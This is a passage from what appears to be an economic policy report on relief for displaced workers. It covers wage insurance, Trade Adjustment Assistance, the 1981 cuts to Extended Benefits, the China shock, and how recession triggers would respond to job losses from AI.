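| Who could get it | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 and over | A random sample of displaced workers in five cities | Displaced workers aged 50 and over |
| Main obstacle | Certification | A full-time job within 26 weeks | Approval before starting the job |
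| Result | Large rise in employment, for about two years | Small effect, low take-up | Too few users for a clear estimate |

Brainard and colleagues report that the Canadian pilot shortened unemployment by 4.4%. Hyman and colleagues think the pilot's 26-week limit helps explain the weak result. In their American data, over 40% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks. Almost nobody used the first American version, which had the same limit and other restrictions.

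The German researchers tested whether telling people about the scheme would help. More people knew about it afterwards, but few more applied, perhaps because the approval rule remained. In the Canadian pilot, the main reason participants gave evaluators for not using the money was that they couldn't find suitable full-time work in time. This points to a more basic problem, because wage insurance makes a poor job offer more attractive but pays nothing to somebody without an offer.

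A broader American scheme need not be expensive. Brainard and colleagues proposed covering all permanently displaced full-time workers who had held their old job for at least two years, whatever caused the layoff. The scheme would replace half their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years. Using figures from 2000 to 2003, they estimated a net cost of $3.5 billion a year, or about $25 per worker. For 2003, when unemployment was high, their estimates ranged from $1.4 billion for the least generous version to $7 billion for the most generous. The cost rises in a downturn without any trigger, because more people lose jobs and more of them have to accept lower pay.

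### Refused petitions and votes

Presidents and legislators created TAA partly to make freer trade acceptable to the people it might hurt, so its record includes its effects on voters. The political scientist Yotam Margalit used TAA petitions to measure trade-related job losses before the 2004 presidential election. According to Equitable Growth's summary, voters punished the incumbent party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, and the effect was larger where officials had refused a greater share of applicants. Margalit checked whether this was because officials had refused more petitions in Democratic areas, and rejected that explanation.

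Two other studies in the same summary are consistent with this. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that, over 25 years, counties with more successful TAA petitions were less likely to ask for tariffs. Refused petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that counties with higher petition approval rates gave Donald Trump a slightly smaller share of the vote in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election.

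Areas with many refusals could differ from other areas in ways that these comparisons miss, and the effect on Trump's vote was modest. The studies also don't settle whether people are angrier when they are refused promised help than when they were never promised any. But they are relevant to the $53,802 figure, because it leaves out any benefit from making trade politically easier. Dolfin and Schochet calculate that TAA's benefits would have exceeded its costs if it had made even a fairly modest contribution to freer trade. If approvals make trade politically easier and refusals don't, strict officials saved money on individual claims but weakened one of the main reasons for having the programme.

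### Europe's threshold of 200 layoffs

The European Union combines a numerical threshold with a political decision on every case. Its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which began in 2007, helps national governments pay for training, job search and other services after large layoffs. Under a 2021 regulation, a government can normally apply when a company, together with its suppliers and customers, has shed at least 200 workers within four months. The threshold used to be 500. The regulation also names automation and digitalisation as qualifying causes, so layoffs due to AI can count.

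Crossing the threshold only allows the government to apply for money, which it must do within 12 weeks. The European Commission then has 50 working days to assess a complete application. After that, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have six weeks to decide, and both must approve the money. These limits add up to about 28 weeks, not counting time spent completing the paperwork. The European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that approval took 41 weeks on average under the earlier rules.

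The fund has remained small. In the seventeen years to 2024, it offered help to fewer than 200,000 workers, while TAA certified about 280,000 in a single year. Its threshold of 200 layoffs also excludes people who lose their jobs a few at a time, unless their government can combine enough layoffs in one industry or region to reach it. In April 2025 the Commission proposed extending the fund to workers in restructuring companies who are about to lose their jobs.

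National governments can start the services before the EU decides on their application and, if it succeeds, claim back part of the cost, usually between 60% and 85%. Workers therefore do not have to wait 28 weeks for help if their government is willing to spend the money first and risk a refusal.

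## Do laws that commit a government in advance survive?

A law that commits the government to relief in advance helps workers only if it still works when they need it. Congress can weaken or repeal any statute by passing another, and in 1981 it cut back Extended Benefits (EB) just as a deep recession was starting.

### The 1981 cut to Extended Benefits

EB originally had a national trigger as well as state ones. When the national insured unemployment rate averaged 4.5% over 13 weeks, every state had to pay the extra benefits. A state could also qualify by itself if its insured rate reached 4% and passed the look-back, or if it had adopted the optional test and its rate reached 5%. These rates included people already drawing EB.

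President Reagan signed the budget law that changed the Extended Benefits (EB) triggers on August 13, 1981, a month after the recession began. According to Price's *1981 and 1982 Changes in the Unemployment Insurance Program*, the national trigger ended that day, and the state thresholds rose to 5% and 6% on September 25, 1982, more than a year into the recession. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-82* (1981) told states to stop counting people on EB toward the triggers.

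Congress had a reasonable complaint about the national trigger. The Senate Finance Committee's *Services Program for Disabled Children, Unemployment Compensation Amendments* (1979) points out that it could add three months of benefits in a state where unemployment was neither especially high nor rising. In *Why Is Insured Unemployment So Low?*, Burtless (1983) called ending it "quite sensible", even though he thought the cuts as a whole had greatly reduced workers' protection. But Congress also raised the state thresholds. At the end of 1982 only fourteen states were paying extended benefits, and Burtless calculates that all fifty would have been paying them under the old law.

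Nobody has an exact count of the workers who lost benefits because of the law. From January 1981 to September 1982, an average of 330,000 people a week drew EB, compared with 535,000 in 1975 and 1976, even though fewer people were unemployed in the earlier period. Burtless attributes less than half of the drop to a fall in regular claims, which leaves a drop of more than 100,000 people a week that the fall doesn't explain. That figure only roughly measures the law's effect, because the period begins before Congress acted and ends just as the higher state thresholds took effect.

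The thresholds also became harder to reach without any further vote. In 1975 the national insured rate was 5.9% and total unemployment was 8.5%. In 1982 the insured rate was only 4.7%, although total unemployment had risen to 9.7%. Burtless found that fewer people who lost their jobs were applying for benefits, and that more of those who applied had already used up part of their entitlement. For a state that matched the national ratio, the change looks like this:

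| Insured-rate threshold | Year of the ratio | Total unemployment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1975 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 1975 | 7.2% |
| 5% | 1982 | 10.3% |

Congress's one-point increase accounts for the first step, and the fall in claims accounts for the larger second step. The National Employment Law Project's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) adds that normal unemployment later fell, so the thresholds chosen in 1981 are too high for recessions that start from lower unemployment.

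Some of the weeks of benefits that workers lost would have gone to places where jobs were easier to find. The U.S. Department of Labor's *An Analysis of the 1981-82 Changes in the Extended Benefit Program* (1985) found that the new triggers caused most of the programme's shrinkage and concentrated benefits on areas and periods of high unemployment.

Congress then had to legislate for the people EB no longer covered. An emergency extension began on September 12, 1982, thirteen days before the state thresholds rose. In states that were not paying EB, it initially added six or eight weeks of benefits, compared with up to 13 under the old trigger. More workers probably lost benefits because of the wait for this law than because of the weaker trigger. In 1975 and 1976 an emergency programme had covered 1.1 million people a week, about 14% of the unemployed, and nothing replaced it until the autumn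 of 1982. The 1981 episode therefore shows that a standing rule can fail, but not that discretion is more reliable.

### Rules that legislators overrode

The formula Congress adopted in 1997 for Medicare's payments to doctors remained law for eighteen years but cut doctors' fees only once, by 4.8% in 2002. If Medicare spent more on doctors than a target tied to national income per head, fees were supposed to fall in later years until the government had recovered the excess. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015), Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to stop further cuts.

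Postponing the cuts made them harder to accept. The original formula limited changes to 7% a year, but from 2006 the override laws required officials to calculate the next cut as if the postponement had never happened. The cut due in January 2012 was 27.4%. Repeal looked expensive because the Congressional Budget Office had to assume that the cuts would take place. In July 2012 it estimated that freezing fees for ten years would cost $273.3 billion. By February 2013 the estimate had fallen by half, mainly because Medicare was spending less on doctors than expected, and Congress repealed the formula in April 2015 (Hahn and Blom, 2015, *The Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA; P.L. 114-10)*). The official baseline thus included savings that Congress kept cancelling, the reverse of how the baseline treated emergency unemployment benefits.

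The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual limits on the federal deficit that fell to zero in 1991, and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. In 1987 Congress raised the limits and moved the date for a balanced budget to 1993. By 1990 the deficit was over $200 billion against a limit of $100 billion. Meeting the next limit would have required enormous cuts, so Congress replaced the deficit limits with caps on spending.

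European governments have treated automatic pension rules in much the same way. *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs* (Weaver, 2011) compares Canada, Sweden and Germany, which all adopted formulas meant to keep pensions affordable as populations aged. Germany's governing parties passed one in 1997 without the Social Democrats, who campaigned against it, won the 1998 election and abolished it. Six years later the Social Democrats introduced a similar formula under another name. In 2008, the year before an election, a coalition of the two largest parties suspended for two years a separate deduction from the annual pension increase. Pensions rose by 1.1% that year instead of 0.46%, and the suspension cost about €2.6 billion.

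Sweden's rule held up better. In 2008 the funds that support its pensions lost more than 21% of their value, so pensions were due to fall by about 3.3% in 2010, an election year. The five parties that designed the system had kept their working group, and they agreed to spread out the cut by averaging the funds' value over three years. They refused to put in new money.

OECD's *Recent pension reforms* gives later examples. Spain suspended its formula for annual pension increases in 2018 and 2019 and postponed another that would have adjusted new pensions for life expectancy. The Netherlands temporarily stopped raising its retirement age. About two thirds of OECD countries still have such a rule, according to OECD's *Pensions protected during COVID-19 pandemic but ageing challenges persist*, so suspension is a recurring risk but not the usual outcome.

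### Why some rules last

Social Security pensions have risen automatically with prices since 1975. Before then, Congress voted for each increase, including seven in the six years to 1973. It has since changed the details, for instance by delaying the 1983 increase by six months, but it has kept the increases automatic.

| Rule | What it does when it operates | Who feels it | If legislators do nothing | What happened |
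|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security indexing | Raises pensions | Tens of millions of pensioners | It continues | Still in force |
| Extended Benefits | Adds weeks of benefits | Workers who have used up regular benefits | It continues | Weakened in 1981 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Pays for training and income support | Workers certified as displaced by trade | It expires | Closed to new applicants |
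| Medicare's fee formula | Cuts fees | Doctors and, indirectly, their patients | Cuts take effect | Overridden 17 times, then repealed |
| German pension deduction | Holds down pension increases | Nearly all pensioners | The deduction applies | Suspended for two years |

In the Medicare and pension cases, governments intervened to pay more than the rule allowed. Pierson's *The New Politics of the Welfare State* describes a "profound difference" between extending benefits to many people and taking them away, and legislators who cancel a cut have the easier task. These cases therefore give little reason to expect Congress to block a relief trigger when it fires.

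Whether such a law survives also depends on the size of the loss it imposes. The ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax rises automatically with wages, so higher earners pay more almost every year without a vote in Congress. Weaver notes that this rule has lasted partly because it lets politicians avoid blame for a tax increase. The annual increases are also small and affect a minority of workers, whereas the scheduled 27.4% cut in Medicare's payments to doctors gave every doctor in the program a reason to lobby against it.

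Extended Benefits (EB) lost much of its reach even though it paid people. The main danger to a relief trigger is that legislators will weaken it while nobody is using it. Pensioners draw benefits for life and notice a change in the formula at once, but unemployed people usually draw benefits for only a few months, and nobody receives extended benefits while the trigger is off. Most of the workers who would have drawn EB in late 1982 still had jobs when Reagan signed the law restricting it in August 1981, and probably few of them knew what an insured unemployment rate was.

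A permanent programme continues if Congress does nothing, so its opponents have to win a vote to change or end it. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) needed a vote to continue, and it ended when Congress did not act. But permanent status can still be weak protection. Congress changed Extended Benefits (EB) through a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and the change was one provision among hundreds. Federal budget law bars reconciliation bills from changing Social Security pensions, but not from changing unemployment insurance.

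### The states that shortened benefits

Rules that pay people do not always last. States have cut regular unemployment benefits, which should have been especially safe because workers draw them in good times and bad. For decades every state offered a maximum of at least 26 weeks. Beginning in 2011, when national unemployment was still around 9%, states such as Missouri, Florida and Michigan passed laws to reduce the maximum. Michigan has since returned to 26 weeks, but sixteen states remain below that level.

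The recession had emptied many state unemployment funds, and those states had borrowed from the federal government to keep paying benefits. Price describes how such loans put pressure on a state. Since 1982 most have carried interest, which the state can't pay from its unemployment fund. If a loan stays unpaid long enough, employers' federal tax rises by 0.3 percentage points, and it rises further in later years. By shortening benefits, legislators could repay the debt with smaller tax increases.

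Federal law influenced which benefits states cut. A state that reduced weekly payments could lose the federal emergency programme, as North Carolina did in 2013, but the condition did not cover the number of weeks, so Missouri could shorten its benefits and keep the federal money. The cut applied to new claims, so people already drawing benefits had no reason to protest, and those who would later lose benefits did not yet know it.

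Most states kept 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, so a rule that commits a government to paying benefits can also survive. But the states that cut weeks did so during or soon after a slump, when their unemployment funds were in debt. Secure funding would remove that motive but not others. In 2021, about half the states ended pandemic unemployment benefits ahead of schedule, even though the federal government was paying for them.

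### Protecting a commitment

A permanent appropriation lets an agency spend whatever the law requires without a new vote each year. With one, TAA applicants would not have had to depend on repeated renewals. But a permanent appropriation doesn't protect benefits from across-the-board cuts, and EB's federal share has been subject to such cuts under a 2011 budget law. In December 2024 Congress permanently exempted railroad workers' unemployment benefits from these cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service. A relief law could include the same exemption from the start.

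States dropped EB's better test whenever they had to share the cost, and full federal funding would remove that reason for dropping it. It would also put the whole estimated cost into the federal budget, making the law harder to pass. Governors could still withdraw, as many did in 2021, unless a federal agency made the payments. That agency would need the staff and wage records to make them.

A dedicated fund gives workers some assurance that the money exists, and makes it easier to see when the money is diverted. But if the fund is too small and runs out, that becomes an argument for cutting benefits, as it did in the states after 2010. A fund invested in shares can also lose value in the same crisis that increases the need for relief, as Sweden's did. A relief fund should therefore hold safe assets and be able to draw on general revenue when it runs out. The 1982 emergency extension drew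 entirely on general revenue.

An independent body could declare that a trigger has been met, but its independence needs protection too. Canada's 1990s pension law relied on long-range forecasts by a chief actuary. If these showed a shortfall and ministers could not agree on a remedy, contributions would rise and pensions would stop rising with prices. Shortly before the first report was due, the government fired the chief actuary, who said that finance officials had pressed for different assumptions. Ministers denied any connection. Preliminary estimates had shown that contributions needed to rise by 0.1% of payroll, but the replacement's report showed a surplus of the same size.

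American law also limits who can hold this power. Congress gave the Comptroller General, the head of its audit office, the decisive role in ordering the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because Congress could remove the Comptroller General and so could not give that office executive power. A relief law can largely avoid the problem by naming a published statistic and an exact formula, as the EB law does.

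Agreement between parties may protect a rule better than any of these legal devices. *Privileging Policy Change?* (Weaver 2016) concludes that automatic pension rules are easier to sustain when the major parties keep pension policy out of electoral competition. De Tavernier, writing for the OECD, recommends wide political agreement before a government adopts such a rule. Sweden's parties had that agreement when they passed their law, and they kept meeting afterward. American parties are less disciplined and have disagreed about unemployment benefits for decades, so a relief trigger in the United States would probably have to survive without such agreement.

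### Binding later legislatures

Some people object to advance commitments on democratic grounds. Voters elect a legislature to set current priorities, but a trigger releases public money on terms chosen by people who may have left office. As earlier laws commit more of the budget, later legislators have less to allocate. Automatic rules can also make it less clear who is responsible, and Weaver observes that voters may see them as a way for the government to avoid accountability.

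Later legislators can still amend or repeal a trigger enacted by ordinary statute. The trigger changes what happens if they do nothing. Under discretionary relief, people who run out of benefits get no more money until Congress acts. Earlier legislators chose that default too, by leaving the law as it was, so it has no more democratic legitimacy than a trigger.

The objection is stronger against a law that only a supermajority can change, because a bare majority could then commit money that a later, larger majority could not redirect. The supermajority requirement might not even protect the law. Weaver doubts that it would have saved the pension rules, because once a large party proposes to relax an unpopular cut, other parties have strong reasons to join it.

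Legislators could instead try to make changes to a relief law easier for voters to see. The law could require a separate recorded vote before Congress raises its threshold or suspends its payments, along with a statement of what displaced workers would get instead. The OECD similarly advises governments that suspend an automatic pension rule to have a concrete alternative plan for financing pensions. A later Congress could still raise the threshold without holding the separate vote, because its new law would prevail over the old one. The requirement would only give opponents of the change a public standard to cite.

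## Would a recession trigger notice a slow, local or permanent loss of jobs?

Extended Benefits (EB) and the Sahm rule respond to a sharp, widespread rise in unemployment, which recessions usually bring. They can miss job losses that are gradual, limited to a few places, or permanent, even when those losses do great harm. The China shock, a surge of Chinese imports that began in the 1990s, displaced workers in all these ways, and economists have followed its effects long enough to see who recovered.

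### Measuring the China shock

Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Over the same period, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. To find out how far the imports caused the fall, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese competition by adding up, over all industries j,

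(Eᵢⱼ / Eⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Eᵢ)

Here Eᵢⱼ is the number of people in area i who work in industry j, Eⱼ is the industry's national employment, Eᵢ is the area's total employment, and ΔMⱼ is the growth in imports from China of that industry's products. If an area with 10,000 workers has 2% of the country's furniture jobs, and furniture imports from China grow by $500 million, its exposure rises by 0.02 × $500 million / 10,000, or $1,000 per worker.

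Imports can also grow because Americans want more of a product, which could hide the damage. The economists therefore used the growth in China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the increase that came from changes in China.

For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years, the share of working-age adults with a job fell by 0.77 percentage points. Only about a quarter of that fall showed up as unemployment. The rest were people no longer looking for work, who made up 84% of the fall among those aged 50 to 64. Weekly wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%. Few people seem to have moved away.

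The main estimates attribute about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to Chinese imports. That figure is less certain than the local estimates because the method compares more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so it misses effects common to all of them. In a comment on the economists' later work, Bertrand (2021) questioned how much of the national decline the China shock explains, but did not dispute that it could leave some communities badly damaged for years.

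### Places recovered before people did

China's share of the American market stopped growing around 2010, but the resulting job losses persisted. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) estimates that by 2019 import competition had lowered the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, and that 86% of this loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate.

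Areas with few graduates did worst. The areas around Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed in the country. In 2000, 43% of working-age adults around Hickory had a manufacturing job and 15.6% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34.2% around Raleigh. In less educated areas like Hickory, job losses spread beyond manufacturing and people stayed put. In better educated areas, the employment rate eventually rose, partly because some people left.

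A newer study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers' records from 2000 to 2019 to separate the effects on areas from the effects on the people who lived in them. The table shows the estimated effect of one standard deviation more exposure. The first three rows count jobs as a percentage of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the last row uses the population at the time.

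| | By 2010 (points) | By 2019 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of adults with a job | −1.4 | About −1 |

By 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs than other areas, but a smaller share of their adults worked, because their populations had grown even faster. More than half of the new jobs were in healthcare and education, and many others were in shops and restaurants. The new jobs went largely to young people starting work and to immigrants taking their first American job.

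However, among people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, the employment rate in 2010 was almost 1 percentage point lower for those from more exposed areas than for those from less exposed ones. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but the exposed workers' prospects for better pay did not recover as well. Those who had started on low or middle wages were less likely to reach a high-paid job. Exposed workers were also less likely to take a job in another area, the opposite of what economists had expected. A rule that ended relief when local employment recovered would therefore have ended it mostly because other people had found work.

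### National unemployment was falling

Official figures show that national unemployment fell from 6.3% in June 2003 to 4.4% in early 2007, while Chinese imports were still rising. The Sahm rule requires a rise of half a percentage point, so it would not have triggered during this period.

The China shock was too gradual to trigger a national rule by itself. MIT's *Q&A* interview with David Autor puts the loss by 2011 at 2.4 million jobs, including 1 million in manufacturing. Spread evenly over a decade, that loss would have been 240,000 jobs a year, or about 0.16% of a labour force of 150 million. Even if none of those workers had found another job or given up looking, national unemployment would have taken about three years to rise by half a point, and a rise of that size triggers the Sahm rule only if it happens within twelve months.

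### One area under both rules

Suppose an area has 100,000 working-age adults, and Chinese imports rise by $5,000 per worker over ten years. The average rise in the 2013 study was about $1,900, so this area is hit hard but is not an extreme case. The table uses that study's estimates and spreads the losses evenly over the decade.

| Year | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labour force | Unemployment rate | Compared with two years earlier |
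|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70,000 | 3,700 | 26,300 | 5.0% | |
| 2 | 69,230 | 3,920 | 26,850 | 5.4% | 107% |
| 4 | 68,460 | 4,140 | 27,400 | 5.7% | 106% |
| 6 | 67,690 | 4,360 | 27,950 | 6.1% | 106% |
| 8 | 66,920 | 4,580 | 28,500 | 6.4% | 106% |
| 10 | 66,150 | 4,800 | 29,050 | 6.8% | 106% |

If the Sahm rule used this area's own unemployment rate, it would never fire, because the rate rises by less than 0.2 points a year. EB's total-rate test would not fire either. Unemployment passes the 6.5% threshold in the ninth year, but it never reaches 110% of its level one or two years before, which the look-back also requires. By the end, 3,850 fewer people have jobs. If the 2,750 who left the labour force had kept looking for work, unemployment would be 10.2%.

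The actual rules are even less sensitive, because EB uses the state's unemployment rate and the Sahm rule uses the country's. If the area has a twentieth of its state's adults, its losses raise state unemployment by less than 0.1 points over the whole decade. If all 3,850 people instead lost their jobs in a single month and kept looking for work, local unemployment would jump from 5.0% to 10.2%, but the state's would rise only to 5.3%. A trigger that covers too large an area can therefore miss even a sudden mass layoff. Using local figures would fix that, but would not solve the problem of slow losses.

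The example leaves out everything else that affects unemployment. Between 2003 and 2007, the national recovery would have lowered the area's unemployment rate, making either rule even less likely to be triggered.

In a Brookings Institution interview about Autor and colleagues' 2021 findings, Hanson suggested raising unemployment benefits or tax credits for low earners in the labour markets hit by a shock. Such a policy would need a local measure that detects harm even when it builds slowly.

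### Which benefits did people draw?

Displaced workers in exposed areas got some help, but little of it came from programmes designed for people who lose their jobs. The 2013 study estimated how much each benefit rose per resident per year for every extra $1,000 of imports per worker.

| Benefit | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
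| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Federal income support, including food aid | $7.20 |
| Education and training grants | $3.71 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) | $0.23 |
| All government transfers | $57.73 |

The estimates for medical benefits and unemployment insurance, among others, are imprecise. The increase in disability benefits, which was more than thirty times the increase in TAA, is much better established. Autor and colleagues calculate that about a tenth of those who lost employment went onto disability benefits, which most recipients keep until they retire or die.

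Autor and colleagues (2021) found that Social Security and Medicare still accounted for most of the increase in the long run. Programmes for poor households hardly responded, even though incomes had fallen.

Pensions and disability benefits have no recession trigger, and claimants don't have to show why they lost their jobs, so they kept paying while unemployment fell. But they went only to people who were old enough to retire or had a disability that prevented them from working. The money also replaced little of what people had lost. Each $1,000 of imports raised transfers by $58 per resident but cut household wages by $549 per working-age adult. None of the studies tested whether longer unemployment benefits or wage insurance would have kept more people in the labour force.

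### Do routine jobs disappear mainly in recessions?

A recession trigger would work better if employers tended to replace workers with machines during recessions. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found evidence of this in routine occupations, such as assembly and clerical work, in which people follow set procedures. Roughly nine tenths of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared within a year of a recession. One possible reason is that reorganising a factory or office costs less when there are few orders to fill.

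If employers adopt AI in the same way, many of the workers they displace will lose their jobs when EB is already on or about to start. The trigger would cover all layoffs, so nobody would have to work out which were due to AI.

But the timing alone doesn't prove that recessions speed up automation. In *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* (2015), Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan note that many middle-skill jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in most recessions whatever happens to technology. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that industries with more routine work had not recovered jobs more slowly than others after recent recessions. That result counts against technology as a general explanation for slow recoveries, though it doesn't rule it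 out for the United States.

Evidence from job advertisements supports Jaimovich and Siu. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), found that employers raised their skill requirements more in cities that the Great Recession hit hardest. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, well after the recession, and the effect was strongest in routine office occupations. Such office work is closer than factory work to the jobs that AI may affect.

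A recession trigger would have caught only part of the manufacturing job loss during the China shock. The share of working-age people employed in manufacturing fell quickly in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001. It also fell in the expansions that followed, especially from 2002 to 2007, whereas it had risen in the expansions of the 1970s and 1980s.

### Earnings after a layoff

Displaced workers lose far more than the pay they miss while unemployed. In a 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers with long service at struggling firms, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found long-term earnings losses that averaged about 25% a year. The loss also depends on the state of the economy. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with a large employer. The men's lifetime loss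 was worth 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

In a slump, displaced workers compete with more people for fewer vacancies, so they may spend longer without work or settle for a worse job, which can hold down their pay for years. Their losses double, which is the best argument for more generous relief in recessions. But workers displaced when every recession trigger is off still lose 1.4 years of pay, which is a large loss.

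For a man who earned $50,000, the loss would be $70,000 in good times and $140,000 in a slump. If benefits replace half his wage, 26 weeks of regular unemployment insurance pay at most $12,500, and a 13-week extension adds at most $6,250. The extension would help him for those three months, but it would cover less than a twentieth of the $140,000 loss. Wage insurance addresses the loss more directly, though TAA's version paid no more than $10,000.

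Losses also seem to be larger when technology has made a worker's skills less valuable. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research in which Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska attribute nearly half of the average earnings loss after displacement to technological change. Workers who lack the skills for new jobs in their old occupation often move to a lower-paid one. A decade after mechanical switches replaced telephone operators in the last century, many of the operators were in lower-paid occupations or had stopped working. A strong national economy may not protect such workers, because the vacancies are for people with different skills.

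### Four scenarios for AI

Dynan and colleagues describe four ways AI might affect the American economy over the next thirty years. They give no probabilities because the scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Unemployment rate | Labour force participation rate | Who gains |
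|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared growth | 0.5 points | No change | No change | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| 2. Unequal growth | 0.5 points | No change | No change | The richest fifth |
| 3. Job losses and new jobs | 0.5 points | Up 1 point over ten years | Down 1 point over ten years | The richest fifth |
| 4. Permanent displacement | 1 point | Up 2 points over thirty years | Down 4 points over thirty years | Owners of capital in the richest fifth |

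In the third scenario, the number of workers falls by 2%, or more than 3 million people at any one time. In the fourth, it falls by 6%, or about 10 million people in today's labour force. By comparison, the Sahm rule can be triggered when the number of unemployed people rises by less than 1 million.

The table shows when each rule would be on in two cases, one where the losses arrive at the pace Dynan and colleagues assume and one where the whole rise in unemployment comes in the first year. Both cases assume that unemployment would otherwise stay at 4.5%, and that a state has the same rate as the country and has adopted EB's total-rate test.

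| Scenario and pace | Sahm rule | Extended Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 3, over ten years | Never | Never |
| 3, in one year | Months 7 to 19 | Never |
| 4, over thirty years | Never | Never |
| 4, in one year | Months 4 to 22 | Months 14 to 33 |

At the slower pace, unemployment rises by at most 0.1 points a year, so neither rule fires. In the fourth scenario, the rate reaches EB's 6.5% threshold after thirty years, but it is then only about 2% higher than two years earlier, and the look-back requires a 10% increase.

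If the losses occur in one year, three of the four tests are triggered. All three turn off within three years because unemployment is no longer rising, even though it stays at its new level and the lost jobs are not coming back.

A threshold without a look-back would respond to lasting unemployment. If Congress set one at 5%, relief would start in the fifth year of the slow version of the third scenario and continue as long as unemployment stayed that high. But it would miss people who had stopped looking for work. In the fourth scenario, participation falls by twice as many points as unemployment rises, so the unemployment rate doesn't capture most of the damage. Drafters would need another indicator to detect it.

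Job losses in these scenarios may be easier to detect than those from the China shock, because Dynan and colleagues expect AI to affect particular occupations across the whole country instead of a few manufacturing regions. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, argues in *AI versus the China Shock* that the comparison should make people less worried about AI, since the China shock was concentrated in a few manufacturing industries and did not expose most workers at all. State and national figures detect widespread losses better than they detect local ones, provided that the losses come quickly. If the losses come slowly, spreading them across the country only makes each local rise in unemployment smaller.

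### Passing and lasting losses

A temporary benefit supports workers until they find another job. After an ordinary recession, employers start hiring again, so most recipients need the money for a limited time. If demand for labour has fallen permanently, there may never be enough jobs for everyone. Legislators then have to either let benefits run out or keep renewing them until they amount to a pension.

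The third and fourth scenarios call for different kinds of relief. In the third, new jobs appear, but AI keeps displacing workers in one occupation after another. Each worker might need help for only a year or two, but the country would need the programme for decades. A permanent programme with time-limited benefits, like regular unemployment insurance, would suit that situation. But six months of benefits may be too short for somebody who has to learn a new occupation. Dynan and colleagues suggest making longer benefits conditional on training or other steps towards a new job, because people search harder as their benefits run out.

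In the fourth scenario, some workers never find another job, so a benefit that lasts two years would only delay the loss of income. Dynan and colleagues discuss several ways to create or free up jobs. Ending payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. The government could hire people to care for children and the elderly, or encourage older workers to retire earlier. Large-scale public employment has a precedent in the 1930s, when two federal programmes each employed about 3 million people out of a labour force of about 50 million.

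The table gives rough costs for different kinds of relief. The figures for unemployment benefits use the 2025 average payment of $464 a week and exclude administration, taxes and changes in behaviour. The last figure comes from Dynan and colleagues.

| Relief | Recipients | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits | 3.4 million, once | $21 billion |
| Wage insurance worth $10,000 per person | 1 million new claimants a year | $10 billion a year |
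| Unemployment benefits all year round | 3.4 million, for as long as the loss lasts | $82 billion a year |
| Unemployment benefits all year round | 10.2 million, for as long as the loss lasts | $246 billion a year |
| A universal basic income of $15,000 a year | Everyone | More than $5 trillion a year |

Paying everyone a basic income would cost about twenty times as much as paying benefits to the 10.2 million people without work, mainly because most of the money would go to people who had not lost their jobs. However, paying only people without work would give them a reason not to take a job. This matters less when jobs are scarce, but even in the fourth scenario most people still work and employers still have vacancies.

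The government would have more money to spend in both scenarios. After thirty years, faster growth would leave federal debt below current projections by an amount equal to 49% of GDP. The economy grows faster in the fourth scenario, but the debt improves no further because all the extra income goes to owners of capital and the government taxes that income at a lower rate. Paying for permanent relief might therefore require a change in tax law as well as a trigger.

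Legislators may not know which scenario they are in until years after the first layoffs. Weekly benefits would help at first in either case. Later offers of training or wage insurance could depend on how long each person has been out of work instead of the national unemployment rate.

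## What should a trigger for AI displacement measure?

At the end of 2026, the standard national figures show no sign that AI is displacing workers on a large scale, but payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. A trigger based on national unemployment would therefore be off today, while one based on those payroll records could already be on.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

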